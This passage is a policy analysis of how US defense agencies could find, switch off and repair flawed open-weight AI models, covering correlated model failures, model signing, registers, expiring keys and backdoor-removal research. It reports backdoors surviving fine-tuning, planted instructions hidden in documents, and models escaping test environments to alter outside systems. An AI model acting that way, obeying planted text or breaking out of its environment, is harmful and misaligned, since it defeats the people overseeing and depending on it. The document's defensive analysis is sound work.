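Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, write that open-weight models have "no undo button". A year earlier, Withers, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called release "effectively irreversible" in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He also sees the appeal of self-hosting, which protects customers if a provider has an outage or retires a model. A remote off switch that let a developer withdraw a dangerous model would also let it retire a useful one, and to the customer the two would look much the same.

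Supporters of open weights largely accept that they can't undo a release. In July 2026 Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google, Palantir, Scale AI, EdgeRunner and many other companies signed a letter published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They conceded that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. But they argued that many teams can examine an open model and repair its vulnerabilities, while reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Three days later NVIDIA launched an alliance that describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

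Withers doubts that the comparison with open-source software works. People can read a program's code because people wrote it, but they can't read weights in the same way. He considered it impractical to isolate a particular bug or backdoor in the weights, and noted that even a well-understood weakness is rarely simple to fix. He now looks a little too pessimistic about detection, since Microsoft's scanner, which needs access to the weights, has found most of the backdoors in its main test. But finding a flaw in the public model doesn't remove it from copies on offline laptops.

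Many of the signatories have a commercial interest. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said free AI "should be great for chips" (Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, 2026). Anthropic, which did not sign, sells closed models.

Huang also rejected the idea that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor, arguing that companies can customize it and control what it can access. Controlling access can stop a model from sending data out, but customizing it is a less reliable protection because a planted backdoor may survive fine-tuning.

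### Do many variants limit a failure?

CSIS hopes that open models will give the Pentagon a more diverse set of suppliers. Twenty companies that all fine-tune Llama would count as diverse in this sense and would compete on price and quality, but if Llama had a serious flaw, all of their models might share it.

Suppose instead that ten military products have ten unrelated base models, and that each base model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that at least one product is affected is

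$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

If all ten products shared a base model, there would be only a 5% chance of trouble, but it could affect all ten at once. With ten unrelated base models, the chance that more than half would be affected is about three in a million. Using different base models therefore makes withdrawals more frequent but much smaller, which is probably a good trade for a military that needs at least some of its products to keep working.

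The calculation assumes that unrelated models fail independently, and they often don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Suppose an agency uses two models and investigates whenever they disagree. When both are wrong, it will notice only if they choose different wrong answers:

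| Pair of models | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Shared failures the agency would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that pick wrong answers at random | 33% | 67% |
| Average pair in the study | 60% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 97% | 3% |
| Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The two Llama models are closely related, so their result is unsurprising. The last pair comes from different companies, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An agency that picked these two for diversity would have gained almost nothing.

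In a larger set of 349 models, a shared architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points and a shared developer by about 7. More accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a second model's opinion may therefore become less independent.

Some of this agreement may only mean that certain mistakes are easy to make. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

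Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to allow for tempting answers. They first measured how differently 38 models write, using file compression. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of one model's text and $C(xy)$ the compressed size of two models' texts joined together, the distance between them is

$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

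If two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately and 150 together, the distance between them is 0.42. If they compressed to 210 together, the distance would be 0.92, because they would share few patterns. After adjusting for the mix of characters in each text, the researchers found that models that were farther apart made fewer of the same mistakes on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the least similar.

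These scores are fairly low, partly because the researchers estimated chance agreement from the other 36 models, so a mistake that nearly every model makes counts as expected. This method is reasonable for judging whether two models are unusually alike, but an agency using one model to check another would be most exposed to those shared mistakes.

Variants can also hide a common failure. If a flaw in one base model appeared in some of its derivatives, used under five product names at five agencies, each agency might treat it as a local fault. Testing may also miss the connection. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, especially ones from the same company, because the graders shared some of their wrong answers.

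### Are open-weight models good enough?

Another objection, unrelated to recalls, is that open-weight models may be less capable than closed ones. If so, soldiers who rely on them will get worse answers even when nobody has found a particular flaw.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Özcan and colleagues reported in 2025 that the gap had narrowed, although Withers had suggested a year earlier that rising costs might widen it. In July 2026, Marks described China's Kimi K3 as a rival to Claude and ChatGPT at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or program that users see).

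A Pentagon contractor may not be able to use the strongest of these, though, because of their Chinese origin or license terms. In practice, many contractors therefore choose between a closed American model and a weaker open American one, such as Nemotron or gpt-oss.

Fine-tuning can make up much of the difference on a narrow task. Scale AI trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion weights, as a research agent and raised its scores by 7 to 11 points on each of four benchmarks. Scale AI sells fine-tuning, but its results are consistent with EdgeRunner's. The objection is stronger for work that is hard to define in advance, such as planning an unfamiliar operation.

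### What could a flawed copy do on an isolated network?

An air gap does not improve a model's advice. Scale AI gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning questions that lacked a necessary fact. The model pointed out the omission 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering, but only 37% of the time when it answered directly. A unit with a slow laptop would be tempted to use the direct setting because it is faster. If the same rates applied in the field, an officer who used that setting to ask how much fuel a convoy needed, but forgot to give the distance, would usually get no warning.

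Bad code written by a model can cause harm outside the network where the model runs. Suppose an engineer on an air-gapped network uses a backdoored model to write software for a radio, and the manufacturer installs that software on 5,000 radios. Deleting the model would leave the vulnerable code on every radio. Investigators would have to trace the code the model had written as well as the copies of the model.

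A second model might not catch the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a model that tends to write a certain vulnerability will also tend to miss it when reviewing or testing code. It cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

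Hostile instructions can also reach the model inside a document that someone carries across the air gap, and they can do more damage if the agency has given the model tools to act on them. Scale AI tested Nemotron 3.5 Bolt with hidden decoys designed to make it waste computing power. Before further training, the model resisted only 47% of them.

Some networks are also less isolated than their operators believe. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a security test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. The testing company had misconfigured the environment, so the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into other systems. A network with no physical connection to the outside is much safer than one that relies on correct settings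 to stay isolated.

A unit may sometimes be right to keep using a flawed model. If the only translation tool at a remote outpost makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 sentences, soldiers may be safer with it than without it. The unit knows this and a developer in California doesn't, which is a good reason to let the unit decide. But the unit can only decide if somebody tells it about the flaw, and it may underestimate harm to other people.

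### Was release the last chance to contain the flaw?

The argument from irreversibility is that nobody can retrieve weights after their release, and some flaws become visible only after many people have used a model. By the time anyone discovers such a flaw, the developer can no longer contain it. Özcan and colleagues similarly warn that people may recognize a threshold for dangerous abilities only after someone has released and misused a model that crosses it.

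If this is right, the check before release should be the strictest. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, so the models that are hardest to withdraw may get the least outside scrutiny.

The argument is most convincing when the danger comes from criminals or hostile governments, who would keep a useful model whatever its developer said. MacCarthy thinks a US ban could help even then, because it could cover download sites and cloud companies. That would make new copies harder to get but do little about existing ones.

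For defense contractors, the argument holds only if containing a flaw means getting every copy back. Release may have been OpenAI's last chance to contain a flaw in gpt-oss, but an Army program can still contain one by switching off its own copies. It also has chances to catch a flaw before it installs the model, gives it new tools or sends it to another unit.

The argument also assumes that a model is widely used only after its weights are released, but a developer can host a model first and publish the weights later. Meta disclosed the Muse Spark 1.1 incident on August 5, ten weeks before it published the weights of version 1.2, so it had time to look for the same behavior in the newer model. Hosting a model first is less likely to expose a backdoor whose trigger ordinary users never type.

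Withers argues that any one model matters less once better ones are available, which makes the lack of a recall somewhat less worrying in the long run. This is less reassuring in defense, where certifying a replacement can take months and an old model may stay in service simply because it still works.

The argument fails completely for flaws that appear only after the developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. Even a perfect check of Llama before release could not have found a flaw that a contractor introduced a year later, and the contractor may be the only one able to notice it.

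## What could do the work of a recall?

The military can't recall an open-weight model, but it could make the copies much easier to find, switch off and replace. Most of the tools for this exist, at least as prototypes, but a contractor has to set up nearly all of them before a flaw appears. They therefore help mainly with future deployments and with holders who cooperate. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues see no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing copies already in circulation (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

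### Signed models and a register of holders

A digital signature lets a contractor check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, hash the files again and compare the new hashes with the list. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the Open Source Security Foundation adopted for these signatures. An organization can use OMS with its own private keys, which should make it suitable for classified networks.

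NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. An agency that starts from a Nemotron model in the catalog can use the signature to confirm that its copy is the one NVIDIA released. Once the agency fine-tunes the model or converts its format, the signature no longer matches.

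CoSAI recommends that whoever changes a model sign the new version and link it to the signed model it came from. An investigator could then trace the model on a soldier's laptop back to NVIDIA, as long as every supplier in between had signed its version. Linking signed versions is the second of CoSAI's three levels of maturity. The first is only signing the files, which wouldn't be enough for a recall. The third adds signed statements about matters such as training data and test results, which software can check automatically.

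A valid signature also doesn't mean a model is safe. If someone had planted a backdoor before NVIDIA signed the weights, the signature would still be valid.

Signatures help to identify a file that somebody has already found. To find the files, an agency would need a register of who holds what, and it could require one by contract. An entry for the offline maintenance laptops in the earlier Llama 3.3 example might look like this:

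| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's own hash | Recalculated after every change |
| Parent's hash | The hash of the integrator's quantized version |
| Original release | Llama 3.3 70B |
| How it was made | Fine-tuned on classified repair records |
| Where it runs | 400 laptops on an air-gapped network |
| Who can stop it | The system administrator, with a telephone number |

The most useful field in the register is the hash of the parent model. If the register were complete, software could start from the hash of a faulty base model and find every model derived from it, directly or through other derivatives. A developer that wrote only to the makers of the direct derivatives would miss the later ones.

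A single register of every model on classified networks would be a valuable target for spies. Keeping a separate register on each network, at that network's classification, would be safer. The developer could publish the hashes of the faulty model, and officials could carry them into each network and search there for matches. They would only have to send out a short answer, such as "finished", though for some programs even that might reveal too much.

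The register would still miss experiments that engineers didn't record. Contractors would also have little reason to add old models unless agencies amended old contracts. AI bills of materials could supply some of the entries, but the guidance on them is new and mostly voluntary.

### Warning the people who hold copies

Software companies already have a public warning system, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each known flaw a number that security teams can use to look for it in their own systems. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models generally shouldn't get these numbers. A jailbreak exploits the way all language models work, so NVIDIA thinks the application around the model should deal with it by controlling access and filtering answers. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a backdoor deliberately planted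 in particular weights.

That exception covers the kind of flaw where a recall would matter most. The rest of the argument is less convincing for military models, because a model running on a laptop may have no outside filter. Models also differ a lot in how easily they can be tricked, and a contractor that had built on gpt-oss would want to know how poorly it resists planted instructions.

The CVE Program has started working more closely with AI developers, but for a different purpose. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models discover in certain software. The program requires reproducible evidence and asks for the range of affected versions, and both would be good rules for notices about models.

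Reports of flaws in the models themselves go to many places. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version. Someone who found a flaw in several developers' models had to report it to each developer separately.

Longpre and colleagues built a single form, with six required fields, that can send a flaw report to several developers, security centers and incident databases at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in developing it, and an early demonstration is online. The form would get the report to people who could investigate the flaw, but not necessarily to contractors who hold copies of the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that organizations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for instance, would receive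 every report tagged "Llama 3.3". A contractor could receive reports the same way, by subscribing to the tag for each base model in its register.

A public notice about a backdoor should list the affected versions and their hashes but leave out the trigger. The trigger could be sent over a classified network, perhaps through the NSA, to the people who test models derived from those versions. Agencies would also have to report flaws outside the classified network, since an agency might be the first to discover one in a model that thousands of civilian companies use.

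People may ignore even a clear warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched the code of open-source projects for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged as unsafe, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%). People had also fine-tuned flagged models into 419 derivatives. One flagged text classifier appeared in 449 projects and had 24 derivatives. None of the recurring code patterns the researchers examined checked where the model had come from.

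Some of those projects may be abandoned, and many of the warnings concern unsafe file formats, which are easier to fix than a flaw in the weights. The developers also had no duty to read the database. A defense contract could impose that duty, for example by requiring the contractor to acknowledge each warning within three days.

### Switching a model off

Many organizations keep an internal repository from which staff install approved software. Administrators could delete a faulty model from it and block the model's hash so that nobody could add it again. This would stop new installations through the repository but would not affect copies already running.

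The software that runs the models could check a list of withdrawn hashes each time it starts. CoSAI already recommends checking a model's signature just before loading it into memory, and the list could be part of that check. After its next restart, the server would not load a withdrawn model. Every derivative has its own hash, though, so an unregistered derivative would pass. Loading only models on an approved list would be stricter, and would also give engineers a strong reason to register their work.

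NVIDIA names Apollo, a Palantir product, as part of the system that deploys Nemotron models in air-gapped networks. Deployment software like Apollo would be a sensible place for such a list, but NVIDIA does not mention withdrawing a model in its announcement.

A more forceful method is to encrypt the weights and control the key. A machine can't run the model until it receives the key, which might expire after 30 days. Some processors have a protected area that can accept the key only if the machine and its software match an approved configuration, so a copy moved to another machine wouldn't run. The agency would withdraw the model by no longer renewing the keys.

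Encrypting a public base model achieves little, because anyone can download it again. The method makes sense only for derivatives, and only if the contractor also deletes its unencrypted working copies. If ordinary software enforces the expiry date, a user could alter the software or set the laptop's clock back. Enforcement in hardware is harder to bypass, but CoSAI says signing and attestation methods for protected hardware and for devices in the field still need research.

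Expiring keys could also disable a working model in combat. Suppose the Army had 5,000 laptops with 30-day keys, and 1% of them failed to renew each time because of jamming, a broken radio or an oversight. About 50 laptops would lose their model every month, or 600 a year. With 90-day keys and the same failure rate, about 200 a year would lose it, but a laptop with a faulty model could keep running it for up to three months after the order to stop.

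An enemy could try to cause these failures. Jamming might prevent a unit from renewing its keys, and someone who stole the credentials for issuing withdrawal orders could shut down every connected copy just before an attack. But an enemy who knows a backdoor's trigger already has some control over the model, so leaving the model running is also dangerous.

The right response to an expired key probably depends on where the model runs. An automatic shutdown seems reasonable for a data center server with a spare model. On a laptop near the front, the expired key might instead trigger a warning and disconnect the model from its tools, while the commander decides whether to keep using it for advice. Requiring two offices to approve each withdrawal order would make stolen credentials less useful. The government should hold the keys itself, since many military users chose open weights to escape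 a supplier's control.

### Repairing the derivatives

The most dependable way to replace a faulty derivative is to repeat its training on a repaired base model. EdgeRunner, for example, could reuse its training records and settings, if it kept them. *ReLoRA* (2026) points out that some companies run thousands of sets of add-on weights, so even a moderate amount of retraining for each adds up to a lot of work whenever the base changes.

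A cheaper method is to calculate how the developer changed the base model and make the same change to the derivative:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{derivative}}+(\theta_{\text{repaired}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights. A tiny model might have three weights, two for ordinary words and one for a secret trigger. It adds the weights of whichever of these appear in the input and misbehaves if the total is above 3.

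| | Word A | Word B | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Repaired base | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Correction | 0.0 | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Derivative | 1.4 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Corrected derivative | 1.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |

When both words and the trigger appear, the derivative's total is 5.2, so it misbehaves. The correction lowers that total to 1.3. Without the trigger, the correction only raises the total from 1.7 to 1.8, so the contractor's fine-tuning is mostly intact.

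The correction works only if the weights are still in the same places. If the contractor had reordered them, as in the defense against jailbreaks that Tan and colleagues proposed, the −4.0 would apply to an ordinary word, which would leave the backdoor in place and make the model worse. A contractor that used this defense would have to reorder the correction in the same way.

A small correction to an already quantized model may disappear when the software rounds the result, so the contractor should correct a full-precision copy and then quantize it again.

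The formula has a second reading. It gives the same result as taking the contractor's changes, $\theta_{\text{derivative}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$, and adding them to the repaired base. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested this kind of addition for moving fine-tuning between versions of a model. OLMo 2 is an open model whose developers also published versions from partway through its training, so the researchers could vary how far apart the two versions were:

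| New version | Source of the added fine-tuning | Test | Before | After | If fine-tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.0 8B | Following instructions | 36.4% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.0 8B | Competition mathematics | 19.3% | 29.9% | 50.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B, last version | A slightly earlier version | School mathematics | 65.5% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, last version | A much earlier version | School mathematics | 65.5% | 17.3% | 75.5% |

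Another of their experiments is closer to a contractor's situation. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model on Turkish, then added the resulting weight changes to the Llama 3.1 chat model. This raised the Llama 3.1 model's score on a Turkish test from 27.7% to 43.2%, the same score as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model. The same method brought no improvement in Sinhala.

The transfer works best when the two versions are close together. It would probably work for a base model that the developer had repaired with a little extra training, but probably not for one retrained from scratch. Even in the worst OLMo case, fine-tuning the damaged model raised its score from 17.3% to 78.7%.

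Add-on weights made for an old base model may not fit a new one with a different structure. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade in which the new base had fewer layers, many of a different type, and a larger vocabulary, so the old add-on weights no longer fit. A developer that wanted its correction to reach existing derivatives would therefore have to repair the old model, even if it no longer supported that model.

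Lin and colleagues measured skills, but a recall works only if it removes the flaw. The most encouraging evidence comes from image models. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) took models with a known backdoor, trained them further on 2,000 images containing the trigger, and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. This cut the backdoors' success rate from more than 91% to less than 2%, while the models kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy. A correction calculated on one model also worked on models trained on different images, if they had the same kind of backdoor. Hardened backdoors in language models may be more difficult to remove.

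Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a single patch on many language models that other people had fine-tuned. They calculated it once for each base model, from the way the model processes harmful and harmless requests, and added it to the derivatives. Their overall score combined safety, resistance to helping with cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability:

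| Base model | Derivatives tested | Points lost in fine-tuning | Points regained with the patch | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 55% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | −11% |

The patch did worst on the 27-billion-weight model, the one closest in size to EdgeRunner 20B. It made that model's derivatives safer but also more likely to refuse harmless questions, a problem EdgeRunner has worked hard to prevent. Three of the eight small Llama derivatives got worse overall. An older method, which also adds a difference between two sets of weights, produced the same average gain on the small Llama models. The three AI models that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

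Han and Takahashi also warn that someone could reverse their patch to weaken a model's safeguards. A developer that published a repaired base would face a similar problem, because an attacker could subtract the original weights from the repaired ones and study the difference. Holders who were slow to update would then be in more danger than before.

For some flaws, a contractor could use a temporary fix while it prepared a replacement. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a short learned prefix, added before the model's input, that makes toxic, biased or harmful answers less likely. The prefix adds only 0.003% to the number of weights, so it would be easy to carry into an air-gapped network, but it might have no effect on a backdoor.

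### Checking that the old copies are gone

Showing that a machine has the new model is much easier than showing that nobody has kept the old one. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how a holder can check a model from the catalog with a public software tool. On hardware that supports attestation, the processor can also sign a record of what the machine has loaded, which an auditor can then check. Neither method would reveal an old copy on a backup drive. If the contractor had encrypted the old model, destroying every copy of the key would be better evidence, provided no unencrypted version remained.

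Auditors could also inspect a random sample of machines. If 5% of the laptops still had the old model, a sample of 59 would very probably include at least one of them:

$$1-0.95^{59}\approx 95\%$$

If only 1% still had it, the auditors would need to inspect about 300 laptops for the same assurance. But they can sample only the machines on their list, and GAO's experience with Air Force equipment shows how unreliable such lists can be.

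A rehearsal would test the whole process. An agency could choose a harmless model, secretly place 20 altered copies of it on its networks, and order staff to remove every version. If they found 14 of the 20, they probably also found about 70% of the copies that were already there. If they found 84 of those, the agency could estimate that there had been about 120. With only 20 planted copies the estimate would be rough, and it would be too low if the other copies were better hidden. But the agency needs some estimate of the total to calculate a completion rate.

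The rehearsal should also time each step. A drill before Claude's withdrawal might have shown how slowly formal notices would reach some contractors.

### What has the military adopted?

As of early December 2026, there is little public evidence that US defense agencies have adopted these measures for open-weight models. Some of the measures may be in use, unannounced, on classified networks.

| Measure | Publicly known status in defense |
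|---|---|
| Signed models | Available for NVIDIA's catalog; no known requirement to sign derivatives |
| Register of holders and lineage | None announced; a September 2026 rule covers models used to write or test software |
| Classified channel for model flaws | None announced |
| Removal from platforms and repositories | Possible, and the Pentagon removed a closed model, Claude, in 2026 |
| Expiring keys or hardware-bound weights | None announced |
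| Transferring a correction to derivatives | Research only |
| Removal drills | None announced |

It would be easiest to start with new contracts. An agency could require each supplier to record the hash of the parent model, keep the training data and settings it used, and name someone who can switch the model off. Someone would still have to search by hand for copies installed under older contracts. None of this would affect holders who don't want to cooperate, such as the Chinese military researchers who built ChatBIT from Llama.
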